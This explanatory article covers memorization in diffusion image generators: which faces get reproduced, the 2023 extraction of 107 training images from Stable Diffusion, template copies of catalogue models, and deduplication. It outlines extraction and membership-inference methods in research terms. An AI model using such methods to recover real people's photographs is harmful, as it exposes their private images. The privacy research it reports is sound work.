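# Which faces diffusion models memorize: public figures and private individuals

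## What it means for an image generator to reproduce a face

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most are diffusion models, which are neural networks that developers train to remove noise from pictures. They make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Developers train them on enormous sets of captioned pictures, mostly from the public web. Many of these pictures show people. Some of the people are public figures, such as politicians, actors or authors, whose role puts them in front of cameras. Others are private individuals, who have no public role but may still have photographs online.

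An image generator occasionally reproduces one of its training photographs almost unchanged, and many of the cases found so far are portraits. It can also produce a new, recognizable picture of a real person. Researchers call both "memorization," but the two outcomes probably have different causes, and they need different tests.

### From captioned pictures to a generated image

The basic training loop comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). Each step picks a training picture, picks a noise level at random from 1 to 1,000, and mixes that much random noise into the picture. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and predicts the noise that was added. The training step then adjusts the network's weights slightly to improve the prediction, and the loop repeats with another picture.

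Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, added the parts on which Stable Diffusion, the open model in most memorization studies, relies. They first train an image compressor, which shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild it. Noising and denoising then take place on that grid, at a fraction of the cost. A text encoder converts the caption into vectors, and these enter the denoising network through cross-attention, a mechanism that links regions of the picture to particular words. Put together, training minimizes this quantity:

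$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)\big)\big\rVert^2\Big],\qquad z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its caption, $\mathcal{E}(x)$ the compressed picture and $\epsilon$ the random noise. As the noise level $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so $z_t$ goes from a nearly clean picture to nearly pure noise. $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the caption in vector form, and $\epsilon_\theta(\ldots)$ is the network's guess at the noise. The squared bars measure how far the guess is from the actual noise, and the $\mathbb{E}$ in front averages that error over pictures, captions, noise draws and noise levels. The formula has no term for faces or names, and none that penalizes copying.

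To generate a picture, the program fills the small grid with random numbers and runs the network on the grid and the prompt. It removes part of the noise the network estimates, usually adds a little new noise, and repeats. After tens or hundreds of rounds, the decoder turns the grid into a full picture. A different random start normally leads to a different picture, even with the same prompt.

Squared error has a property that bears directly on copying. The guess with the smallest expected error is always the average of the possible answers, weighted by how probable each one is. With a finite training set, the possible answers are simply the pictures in it. So a network that minimized the loss perfectly would, for a given caption, clean a noisy grid towards

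$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_i k_i\,w_i\,x_i}{\sum_i k_i\,w_i}$$

where the sum runs over the different (compressed) training pictures with that caption, $w_i$ is larger the closer picture $x_i$ lies to the noisy grid, and $k_i$ is the picture's copy count: how many identical or nearly identical versions of it the training set holds. As the noise shrinks, one picture takes nearly all the weight. The perfect network could therefore return nothing but training pictures.

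The version of Stable Diffusion from which researchers tried to extract training images in 2023 had 890 million parameters and 160 million training images. That is fewer than six parameters per image, so the model could not store them all in detail. Which images it stored depends partly on how often each one appeared during training. A photograph with 100 copies in the training set appears about 100 times as often as a photograph with one, so fitting it lowers the average error by correspondingly more.

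Image generators have changed since 2022. *Mage-Flow* (Microsoft Mage Team, 2026) describes a general move from the older U-Net networks to large transformers, the architecture behind language models, and to rectified flow, in which the network predicts a direct path between noise and picture. Recent open generators have from about 4 billion to 80 billion parameters. Training still consists of corrupting training pictures and scoring the network on how well it undoes the damage, so copying remains possible in principle. However, the copying rates that researchers measured on the 2022 models may not apply to newer ones.

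### Near-copy, likeness and membership

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the strictest definition now in use. A training image is extractable if some efficient procedure, which does not receive that image, can get the model to output a picture within a small fixed distance of it. The recovered picture is a near-copy, almost identical to the training image apart from small differences such as compression. In the paper's best-known example, the prompt was "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist and author, and Stable Diffusion returned her Wikipedia profile picture, nearly pixel for pixel. It was one of 109 images recovered from the model.

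The same team also prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, and the result was clearly recognizable as him. However, the four closest training images were all more than 0.3 away on the team's distance scale, and a near-copy had to be within 0.15. The model had produced a new picture of a real person, so the team did not count it as memorized. They added that new, recognizable pictures of someone can also harm that person's privacy.

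Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, make the same distinction in different terms. They use "memorization" for the replication of a specific training image and "imitation" for a person or style that stays recognizable across different prompts. They estimate that imitation begins at a few hundred training images, which they call the imitation threshold. When a prompt contains an unfamiliar name, a generator still produces a plausible face that fits the sex and ethnicity the name suggests, so a convincing portrait alone is not evidence that the model is reproducing a real person. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, call this identity fabrication and demonstrate it with misspelled celebrity names. "Jodie Foster" produces the actress's face, while "Jolie Fuster" produces a stranger's.

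Membership inference tests whether a photograph the investigator already has was in the training set. It recovers no picture, and Nasr and colleagues class it as a mild breach compared with extraction. It is also hard to do on large generators. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, reworded a picture's caption in many ways and checked whether the model's output stayed close to the picture. Given one training image and one outside image, their method ranked the training image higher about 66% of the time on four versions of Stable Diffusion, where guessing would give 50%. When they capped the false alarm rate at 5%, it caught 14 to 18% of the training images. Pooling the evidence from 30 images raised the ranking score above 95%, which helps the owner of a collection much more than the subject of a single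 photograph.

Earlier papers often reported far better detection. Many of them tested models after fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of images), which leaves a much stronger trace of each image than the original training does. Qi and colleagues' weak result on single images suggests that an ordinary web picture leaves little trace in the finished model. But that result is an average, and a few photographs could be strongly memorized without noticeably changing it.

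### Measuring the resemblance

Pixel distance is the simplest measure for near-copies. Nasr and colleagues subtract two pictures pixel by pixel, square the differences, average them and take the square root, which gives a number from 0 (identical) to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG puts it about 0.02 from the original. The Lotz picture was 0.031 from its original.

Pixel distance can make unrelated images look like copies and can miss real copies. In an experiment on 32-by-32-pixel images, nearly all the pairs with a distance below 0.05 were blue skies or green landscapes that shared only a colour. A slightly cropped or shifted copy can be far from its original because its pixels no longer line up with the original's.

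Copy-detection scores avoid much of this problem. The usual one is SSCD, which Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues built at Meta for content moderation and described in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). They trained a network to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, so that a picture and its altered versions (cropped, blurred, flipped, or with text or emoji pasted on) get similar lists and unrelated pictures get different ones. The score is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Under their definition, two images are copies only if both derive from the same two-dimensional source, so two portraits taken a second apart in one sitting are not copies.

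In practice, researchers use a cut-off on a similarity score to separate copies from images that are only similar. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built *MONET*, a dataset of 103.8 million pictures for training generators, and treated pairs scoring above 0.75 as duplicates. At that setting, about 90% of flagged pairs on a standard benchmark are true copies. When they inspected their own pairs by eye, they found crops, flips, colour shifts and watermarked versions above the cut-off, and related but distinct pictures below it, such as different frames from one series.

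Researchers detect a likeness with a face similarity score, since neither of the other two kinds of score does so. A face recognition model converts each face into a list of numbers, and the score is again the cosine similarity between the lists. Alper and colleagues generated four pictures per name and averaged their similarity to the person's Wikipedia photograph. For the actress Casey Wilson, two models of the SDXL family scored above 0.37, while two of the Flux family scored below 0.07 and produced generic faces.

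When people rated how closely 100 of the SDXL portraits resembled the real photographs, their ratings correlated with these scores at 0.56 overall, but at 0.74 for White faces, 0.44 for Black faces and 0.36 for Asian faces. The correlation was also lower for women than for men. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety for some people than for others. A high score doesn't show whether a portrait is a near-copy of a training photograph or a new image of the same face, since both can match the face. Telling them apart requires comparing the portrait with the training photographs, which few developers of current generators publish.

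### Fame, photographs and copies

Most of the published examples are portraits of well-known people. Fame can affect what a model memorizes only through the files and captions in its training set, which may contain more different photographs of a famous person or more copies of the same photograph.

Fame and photographs are only loosely linked. Alper and colleagues measured fame by Wikipedia page views and found correlations of 0.36 to 0.53 with the face similarity score, depending on the model. Fame accounts for roughly an eighth to a quarter of the variation in likeness, perhaps somewhat more allowing for noise in the score. Verma and colleagues counted the training images directly, and their illustrated examples of celebrities range from 3 images to about 90,000. They could not rely on searching the captions for names, because on average only 60% of the images whose captions name a person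 or art style show that person or style. Captions that name Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the mother of Tom Cruise, sometimes accompany pictures without her. Mentions are also uneven. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the web-scraped dataset CommonPool, found about 113,000 samples with celebrity names, and Donald Trump's name appeared far more often than any other.

Some developers now deliberately strengthen the link between names and faces. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model rates how widely the public recognizes each of millions of named things, including celebrities, and the developers then collect pictures of them. The pipeline produced over 27 million pairs of an image and a name. Developers also increasingly replace web captions with machine-written ones, which could remove names. In *Z-Image* (2025), however, the captioning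 model receives background information about each picture so that it names public figures correctly. A stranger's holiday photograph would more likely be captioned "a woman on a beach", without a name that a later prompt could use.

The number of copies of a photograph in a training set is distinct from the fame of the person it shows. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 different photographs of one woman and 1,000 copies of a single photograph of another. Both faces appear equally often in training. The first woman's name is paired with many poses, ages and backgrounds, so the model is more likely to learn a general likeness of her. The second woman's name is always paired with the same image, so the easiest way for the model to lower its loss is to reproduce that image. Deduplication, the removal of repeated images before training, would leave one photograph of the second woman and all 1,000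 of the first.

The entries below show where four kinds of people typically fall on these scales. No one has measured these positions across a whole dataset.

| | Fame | Different photographs | Copies of one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | High | Hundreds to tens of thousands | High for publicity pictures, low for most others |
| Minor public figure | Modest | Few | Can be high for one official portrait |
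| Paid photographic model | Face widely seen, name mostly unknown | Varies | High where many shops or sites reuse a shot |
| Private individual | None | Few, often without a name | Usually one or a handful |

Celebrities are a poor test case because they tend to score high in every column. The middle rows are more informative. Lotz is far less famous than Obama, yet the generator reproduced a photograph of her and made a new picture when prompted for him. A catalogue model whose name nobody types can still appear in the same shot on hundreds of pages. A picture also may not fit the row for the person it shows, since a private person's picture can become a meme and a film star's school photograph may be on only one obscure site.

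An image generator might reproduce a portrait because the person is famous or because the picture appears many times in its training data. If repetition is the cause, a film star's school photograph should be about as safe as anyone else's, and a private person's safety would depend on nobody reposting the picture. If fame has an effect of its own, obscurity protects people even when their pictures spread. Either way, someone whose photograph went online once is in the low-risk group, but that does not settle how low the risk is, or whether a generator sometimes reproduces a photograph that appeared only once in its training data.

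## The 107 images recovered from Stable Diffusion in 2023

The best-known evidence on whose portraits diffusion models reproduce comes from a search that looked mainly at pictures with many copies in the training data. Nasr and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in January 2023 and published the final version that August. Other researchers usually cite it under its first-listed author, Nicholas Carlini. The team mainly tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model whose training pictures came from a public dataset, so they could compare its output with the originals. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) still uses this model, and its examples include the caption of the Ann Graham Lotz portrait.

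### How the search worked

Comparing all of Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images pixel by pixel was infeasible, because they form about 13 quadrillion pairs and each full-size image holds 786,432 numbers. The team instead ran each image through CLIP, a network that summarizes a picture in 512 numbers and gives similar pictures similar numbers. This cut the computation per comparison by a factor of more than 1,500. They counted two images as near-duplicates when their CLIP summaries had a high cosine similarity.

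They then picked the 350,000 most duplicated images, about one in 460, and used their captions as prompts. They chose these images because earlier work had found that models memorize repeated examples orders of magnitude more often than unrepeated ones.

For each caption, the team generated 500 pictures from different random starts, 175 million pictures in all. To make this feasible, they used fewer and larger denoising steps than usual, which lowered picture quality but made generation about ten times faster.

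The team then looked for near-copies without consulting the training images. If many random starts lead to the same picture, the model has probably memorized it. So the team compared the 500 outputs for each caption with one another and looked for groups in which every picture closely matched every other. They flagged a caption if its largest group had at least 10 pictures. They chose that threshold by hand to keep false alarms at an acceptable level, and it misses any memorized photograph that the model returns fewer than 10 times.

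Plain pixel distance produced too many false matches, for example between different pictures with the same gray background. The team therefore divided each picture into 16 square tiles and used the distance between the two tiles that matched worst:

$$d(a,b)=\max_{j=1,\dots,16}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in T_j}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two generated pictures, $T_j$ is the set of colour values in tile $j$, and $n$ is the number of values in a tile.

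The change can keep portraits of different people from counting as a match just because they share a backdrop. Suppose two studio portraits have the same backdrop, and the faces fill 4 of the 16 tiles and differ by 0.3 in each. The distance over the whole picture is $\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{16}\times 0.3^2}=0.15$, exactly the team's limit for a near-copy. The tiled distance is 0.3, which is above the limit.

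The team used the training images only at the end, to check which of the flagged pictures were real copies. The search itself required only captions and the ability to run the model. Knowing the captions is still a large advantage, and Nasr and colleagues describe their set-up as a worst case. Someone who wanted a particular stranger's photograph would have to guess its caption on the web, or at least enough of it.

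### 107 near-copies

The search recovered 94 training images within a pixel distance of 0.15. The team also checked the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs by eye and found 13 more near-copies that fell outside that limit, for a total of 107. The preprint has the same two counts but gives the total as 109, apparently by mistake, and the published version has 107.

The flagging rule could identify 50 memorized images with no false alarms. When the team loosened it enough to catch every near-copy, more than half of the flagged images were still near-copies.

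The 107 images came from 350,000 captions, or about 1 image per 3,300 captions. Stable Diffusion reproduced almost none of the most duplicated pictures in its training set, or at least not often enough for the rule to detect them.

The team made a stricter count of copies for each extracted image by comparing it with all 160 million training images and counting those within a pixel distance of 0.1, which allows for compression and small changes in brightness. Most had at least 100 copies. A hundred copies make up less than one millionth of the training set, so the model can store a picture that is rare in the data as a whole.

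Images with fewer than 100 copies may also be memorized. Nasr and colleagues call the figure an upper bound because they chose the most duplicated pictures, so their search included few images with low copy counts. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) cites an earlier finding that almost a third of the two billion pictures in LAION-2B, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion, are near-duplicates. Nasr and colleagues tried captions for only 0.2% of the training images. A photograph with five or ten copies was probably not among them. They also ran a smaller search for unusual images with no copies and recovered none from Stable Diffusion.

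### Why most repeated pictures stay out of reach

Webster repeated the extraction with a method that needs much less computation and found a similar number of exact copies, 71 in the final count. The method relies on the fact that memorized captions produce a sharp picture after a single denoising step, when ordinary captions still produce a blur.

The averaging property of squared error explains this. When the grid is pure noise, it is about equally far from every training picture, so the weights $w_i$ in the formula for the perfect network's guess are nearly equal and cancel out:

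$$\hat{x}\approx\frac{\sum_i k_i\,x_i}{\sum_i k_i}$$

The first guess is therefore an average of all the pictures with that caption, with each copy counted separately. If a thousand different pictures have the caption "portrait of a woman", the average is a blur. If 95 of the 100 pictures captioned with the same headline are copies of one photograph, the average is 95% that photograph, and the model is close to it before the random start has had any influence.

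The same reasoning suggests that copies matter most when they share a caption, and Webster's data fit this. Repetition alone was not enough for the model to memorize an image. Copies of the images it reproduced shared captions significantly more often than copies of other heavily duplicated images did.

This could make publicity pictures easier to recover than other popular pictures. Publicists for a book tour or a television series send out one photograph with one headline, and dozens of sites print both unchanged. A private person's photograph that spreads as a joke may get a new caption on every page. If so, it would be harder to recover than a publicity picture copied the same number of times. Nobody appears to have tested this on photographs of people.

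A membership test can also distinguish recovered images from images made by another model. In *GenAI Confessions*, Bohacek and Farid (2025) had Stable Diffusion redraw 74 of the recovered images from their captions, with increasing freedom to depart from the original. They did the same with control images that DALL-E 2 had generated from the same captions. Stable Diffusion's versions of the training images stayed much closer to the originals than its versions of the controls did. A classifier using only these distances identified 90% of the training images with a false positive rate of 1%.

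Qi and colleagues detected only 14 to 18% of ordinary web pictures at a false alarm rate of 5%. The comparison is rough, because Bohacek and Farid's controls were machine-made and may have been easier to tell apart. But the wide gap suggests that the 107 images are exceptional, so the people in them are not a representative sample of the people in the training set.

### Imagen

Nasr and colleagues ran a smaller version of the search on Imagen, a non-public Google model with 2 billion parameters. They used the 1,000 most duplicated prompts, again generated 500 pictures for each, and recovered 23 training images, a rate of 2.3%. They call this significantly higher than Stable Diffusion's rate and take it as evidence that memorization depends heavily on model size, training time and dataset size.

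The two rates are not directly comparable. Imagen's comes from its 1,000 most duplicated images and Stable Diffusion's from its 350,000 most duplicated, most of which had fewer copies than the top 1,000. A fair comparison would use Stable Diffusion's own top 1,000, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 107 images came from there. If 23 of them did, the two models would have the same rate. Imagen may well memorize more, since it is larger and trained for longer on fewer images, but these two rates don't establish that.

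The team neither published the 23 images recovered from Imagen nor described their subjects, because Imagen's training set includes non-public data. The images therefore provide no evidence about whose faces diffusion models reproduce.

### The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz

The example on the first page of the paper is the Wikipedia portrait of Anne Graham Lotz. Wikimedia Commons lists her organisation, AnGeL Ministries, as the source of the picture, and the file name there dates it to October 2008. Its caption in Stable Diffusion's training set, "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", misspells her first name.

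When the team typed only the misspelled name, Stable Diffusion returned the photograph with the same pose, clothes and background. The differences from the original were barely greater than those a round of JPEG compression would cause.

It matters that a plain name was enough, because a name contains no information about the face. Nasr and colleagues point out that a name can only work if the model has already learned the face that goes with it. Someone with full access to a generator can instead search for a string of numbers that makes it produce almost any face, including faces that weren't in its training data, so success with that method proves little about what the model memorized.

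*The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal article on copyright and generative AI, prints the two portraits side by side to illustrate memorization. It quotes the argument that the model must have stored the picture somewhere, because nothing else could explain the match. It contrasts the portraits with a generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, an English town. That picture shows that the training data contained Darth Vader, but there was no original of the scene for the model to copy. Nasr and colleagues are more cautious, and note that engineers and lawyers still disagree about whether a network "contains" its training data in this sense.

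Lotz has a public role and a Wikipedia page, but far fewer people would recognize her than a film star. The case therefore shows that a model can memorize the portrait of someone who isn't a celebrity. Repetition in the training set is a likelier cause than fame. The picture's free licence lets anyone republish it with credit, which probably helped it spread, although the paper gives no copy count for this photograph. The paper also doesn't say how many other photographs of her the training set held. If there were few, almost every caption with her name would have been paired with this image.

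The portrait is weak evidence for or against the memorization of private individuals' faces. The team chose to display it partly because its subject was a public figure and its licence allowed them to print it.

### Public figures in the search and in print

According to Nasr and colleagues, 58% of the recovered images were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject. Another 17% were mostly products for sale, 14% were logos or posters, and the rest were other art or graphics.

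The paper does not name the 62 people, say how many were public figures, or define "recognizable." The word could mean that the annotators knew who the person was, or only that the picture clearly showed someone's face. Under the second reading, an unknown model in a clothing advertisement would count.

For the people in its printed examples, the team chose only public figures, such as politicians, musicians, actors and authors, who had knowingly put their pictures online, so that the paper itself would not expose anyone. The rule is sensible, but it could easily lead readers to think that nearly all of the 62 people in the recovered images were famous. The printed examples can't show what share were, because they could look exactly the same if 30 of the 62 had been private individuals.

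The search is a subtler problem, because it affects the recovered images themselves. The link between the people searched and the people recovered is simple arithmetic:

$$\frac{R_{\text{public}}}{R_{\text{private}}}=\frac{S_{\text{public}}}{S_{\text{private}}}\times\frac{r_{\text{public}}}{r_{\text{private}}}$$

$S$ is the number of photographs of each kind of person among the 350,000 images searched, $R$ is the number recovered, and $r$ is the share recovered. The first fraction on the right depends on whose photographs websites copy most, so only the last fraction shows whether a public figure's photograph is easier to extract than a private individual's.

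The paper doesn't report what share of the searched portraits, or of the recovered ones, showed public figures. Without the first share, the recovered images can't show whether fame made a portrait easier to recover. If 95% of the searched portraits showed public figures and fame made no difference, about 59 of the 62 recovered portraits would show public figures. If only 60% of the searched portraits showed public figures and the same 59 were recovered, public figures' portraits would have been about 13 times as likely to be recovered as other people's.

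The first case seems closer to the truth, since a photograph that appears on a hundred web pages is often there because its subject is a public figure. But shops also reuse pictures of models, and news sites reprint photographs of people caught up in events. The search would have included some of these people too, and the flagging rule could not treat them differently from public figures.

That most of the 62 portraits show public figures is a plausible guess, but the study didn't establish it. Even if the guess is right, the choice to search heavily duplicated pictures could fully explain it. The 58% figure could also reflect which pictures were searched. It would be evidence that models memorize faces especially readily only if people were the main subject of much less than 58% of the 350,000 images searched, and the paper doesn't report that share.

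A proper test would compare public and private people whose photographs have the same number of copies and similar captions. Stable Diffusion's training set was public, so someone could have run this test at the time.

### The published lists of memorized captions

Other researchers have released lists of captions that prompt models to reproduce training images. In principle, anyone could use these lists to count the public figures and private individuals in the images, but no one appears to have done so. The papers that introduced or reused the main lists do not separate the two groups.

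Researchers most often reuse Webster's list of 500 captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024), which ran all 500, comes closest to describing the list's contents. It says the outputs were often "closely related to either celebrity, movie, or book titles". That fits the idea that publicity material dominates, but it is an impression, and it also covers film posters and book covers that may show nobody.

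Counting names in the captions would not show how many of the images depict public figures and how many depict private individuals. The public lists include "Here's Who Ian McShane May Be Playing" in a season of *Game of Thrones*, which names a well-known actor, and "The No Limits Business Woman Podcast", which names nobody. A podcast's cover picture may well show its host, who could be a minor public figure or close to a private individual. Checking requires the pictures, but *Webster Memorized GT Images*, a Hugging Face collection of the training images behind the list, has only 351 of the 500 because the web links to the other 149 no longer work.

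Counting captions also overstates the number of people involved. In *MemBench*, Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) traced 325 of Webster's captions to 111 different images, counting pictures with the same layout as one. Their own list of 3,000 prompts for the first generation of Stable Diffusion corresponds to only 151 images.

Hong and colleagues' method starts from a sentence of blanks rather than from duplicated training images. A language model proposes words for one position at a time, and the program tends to keep words that strongly change the image model's first guess at the noise, which is a sign of a memorized caption. For each promising sentence, the team generated 100 pictures, looked for clusters of at least 20 similar ones, and used a reverse image search to find the original on the web. A person then checked the match. The team also created variants of these prompts and Webster's, which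 is why the list has so many prompts for so few images.

This method avoids deliberately selecting heavily copied pictures, but it has other biases. A language model is much more likely to generate common words than an unknown person's name, and a reverse image search can only find pictures it has indexed. Both probably favour widely posted photographs, and Webster's prompts reintroduce the bias towards heavily copied pictures. Hong and colleagues report "a substantial number" of images of people and of commercial products, but don't say who the people are.

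Even if someone identified all 62 people in Nasr and colleagues' portraits and found no private individuals, the true share of private people could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. This limit would apply only to portraits recovered by this kind of search, which included hardly any photographs with few copies in the training data.

One well-known case does involve someone with no public role. Hong and colleagues mention that prompts containing the word "Afghan" led Midjourney, a commercial generator, to reproduce the photograph known as the Afghan girl. Its subject was a young refugee whose name the public did not know for years. The portrait became famous on a magazine cover and spread from there. Midjourney does not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can count the copies of the photograph in it. But if repetition leads to memorization, a generator should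 be able to reproduce a private person's photograph that has spread this widely, even when the prompt doesn't include the person's name.

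## Catalogue models and generators trained on deduplicated data

If repetition makes a generator memorize portraits, deduplication should largely prevent it. Developers began removing repeated pictures from training sets in 2022, and the generators they trained on those sets produced far fewer exact copies. Copies with one part of the picture changed proved harder to eliminate. Many of these reproduce pictures from online shops, and some show paid models whose names few shoppers know.

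### Why pictures with few duplicates still come back

Webster found these partial copies in 2023 while repeating the search for exact ones. Some captions made Stable Diffusion produce a sharp picture after a single denoising step, which usually indicates memorization, but the result didn't match the training picture with that caption. When Webster searched the rest of the training set, the closest match was often a photograph from an online shop. In one example, the training set held many pictures of the same furnished room with carpets of different colours. Stable Diffusion reproduced the room almost exactly, and only the carpet's colour varied.

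Such an output is a template copy, a near-copy of most of a picture with one region that can change. Webster confirmed template copies by masking the changing region and measuring the pixel distance over the rest.

An ordinary duplicate count compares whole pictures, so it misses a background that many of them share. Suppose a shop shows 1,000 carpets in the same room, and the carpet fills a quarter of each picture. If any two carpets differ by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the whole pictures is $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.4^2}=0.2$. That is twice the limit *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* used to count copies, so each picture would have a copy count of one, even though the other three quarters of it appear 1,000 times in training.

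The averaging property of squared error explains why the room comes out sharp. When the grid is pure noise, the perfect network's first guess is the average of all the pictures that fit the caption. If those $n$ pictures share a region, the average is

$$\hat{x}\approx m\odot s+(1-m)\odot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

Here $s$ is the shared content, $v_i$ is the content that only picture $i$ has, $m$ is a mask that equals 1 in the shared region and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is multiplication position by position. Averaging the pictures leaves the shared region unchanged and blurs the rest, which later denoising steps fill in.

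Images in a clothing catalogue often differ only in the print on a shirt, while the fashion model's face, hair and pose stay the same.

Repeated captions also contribute to copying, but template copies seem to need less exact repetition. Duplicates of the exactly copied pictures tended to share a caption. Template copies come from product listings, whose captions vary along with the pictures and share only a phrase such as "area rug". One caption can therefore lead to several rooms, which other captions can also produce.

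A generator can reproduce these templates without a prompt. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) repeatedly added noise to a picture and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it. The model often settled on a furnished room that shops reuse to display different artworks, and kept producing it for thousands of rounds. The captions of the matching web pictures described the artwork but not the room. T-shirt listings similarly describe the shirt but rarely the person wearing it.

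### Copies from generators with and without deduplication

Webster counted exact and template copies in several generators:

| Generator | Deduplicated training data? | Exact copies | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd | Yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 |

The table omits exact copies of pictures whose captions differed from the prompt. Webster found 37 of those in Stable Diffusion 1 and 5 in Midjourney. Templates make up 39% of the copies in the table for Stable Diffusion 1 and at least 80% for each of the others.

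Webster writes that the search found no exact copies in Stable Diffusion 2, but the table lists 4. Hong and colleagues later attributed 25 memorized images to Webster's prompts for that model, which is the sum of 4 and 21. The table is therefore probably right, though exact copies were rare in either case.

Webster searched some generators much more thoroughly than others, so the counts are not copying rates. For DeepFloyd, an open model from 2023, Webster tried only the 500 captions that looked most promising on Stable Diffusion 1. For Midjourney, Webster entered about 100 prompts by hand. These captions could not reveal pictures that only the newer generators had memorized. Hong and colleagues' search, which doesn't start from known duplicates, raised the total from 25 to 55 images for Stable Diffusion 2 and from 17 to 51 for DeepFloyd.

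Hong and colleagues also found a likely reason deduplication missed so many. When they looked up the copied pictures on the web, they often found more than 100 images with the same layout and different colours. They say the developers of Stable Diffusion 2's training set removed duplicates by web address, which would leave every colour variant in place. Webster says the developers instead used a perceptual hash, a short code that records a picture's coarse pattern. This method is a little stricter, but Aubin and colleagues found such codes unreliable for pictures with a changed crop, colour or background.

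Aubin and colleagues therefore added a second pass with a copy-detection score when they built MONET. It removed 5.2 million pictures that matching by web address and hash had missed, including some that differed mainly in their background. This should shrink template families considerably. However, variants that score below the cut-off stay in the dataset, so the part of the picture they share still repeats.

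Training new generators on cleaner data also doesn't change the old ones. Other developers made the community models OpenJourney and Realistic Vision by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1. Webster found 73 exact copies in OpenJourney and 90 in Realistic Vision, so fine-tuning had not removed the memorized pictures.

### Deduplication and the text encoder

The fall in exact copies between the first two generations of Stable Diffusion may have a different cause. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No attribute it mainly to a change in how the generator handles short prompts.

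The first generation's text encoder always receives 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program pads shorter prompts by repeating the end-of-text token, whose vector summarizes the whole prompt. All the memorized captions researchers had reported were shorter than 40 tokens, so the denoising network received more than 30 nearly identical summaries with each one. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a different text encoder, which pads prompts with a neutral token.

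Kim and No tested this on 458 captions that made Stable Diffusion 1.4 return exact copies. They replaced the repeated marker with an exclamation mark and compared the new pictures with the original outputs. The average copy-detection score was 0.14, far below their cut-off of 0.5. The repeated marker clearly helps trigger copying in the first generation of the model. The experiment can't show how much removing it reduced copying in the second, because the training data changed at the same time.

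Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, came closer to isolating the effect of deduplication. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, compared two small models that used the architecture of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The company removed only exact duplicates from the training data for one model, and also removed near-duplicates for the other. It repeated the 2023 search on both. The stricter deduplication reduced the number of potentially memorized examples to about a fifth.

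Both models presumably had the same text encoder, so the neutral token can't explain the difference. The first model still produced groups of nearly identical pictures, which suggests the neutral token alone was not enough. Both explanations are probably partly right.

But the company's test would have missed many template copies. Like the test Carlini and colleagues used, it compared two outputs by their worst-matching tile. Two pictures of the same person in different shirts differ most in the tiles showing the shirt, so they would not count as a match. The fivefold drop is therefore mainly a drop in copies of whole pictures.

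Automatic scores can also miss template copies when they compare each output with the training image paired with its prompt. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that, for Stable Diffusion, this copy-detection score averaged 0.90 for exact copies but 0.17 for template copies, the same as for images the model had not memorized. Part of the reason may be that a template caption often reproduces a training image other than its own. Comparing outputs from the same caption with one another worked much better. Those from template captions scored 0.90 on average, against 0.35 for ordinary captions.

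### Ordinary prompts and a real model's face

Most captions in these searches were long and specific, so few users would type them by chance. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026) asked whether short prompts for everyday products could have the same effect. They focused on print-on-demand shops, which print customers' designs on shirts, phone cases and similar goods. These shops usually use software to paste each design onto an existing photograph, so one photograph of a human model can appear with a huge number of different prints.

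The team collected 108 product phrases from shop categories, added simple descriptions such as a colour or "floral", and generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared the pictures with the product masked out, inspected them by eye and searched the web for their sources. They needed no access to the training data. Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one template copy, and the team identified 67 different templates.

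One of the prompts, "blue Unisex T-Shirt", produced the face of a real person. The paper also prints three generated pictures of people next to the catalogue photographs they resemble, which come from the print-on-demand sites Redbubble and Zazzle. The prompts named a type of shirt or dress but no person. A 2018 *GQ* article had already named one of the three people and called that person "the accidental model of the alt-right".

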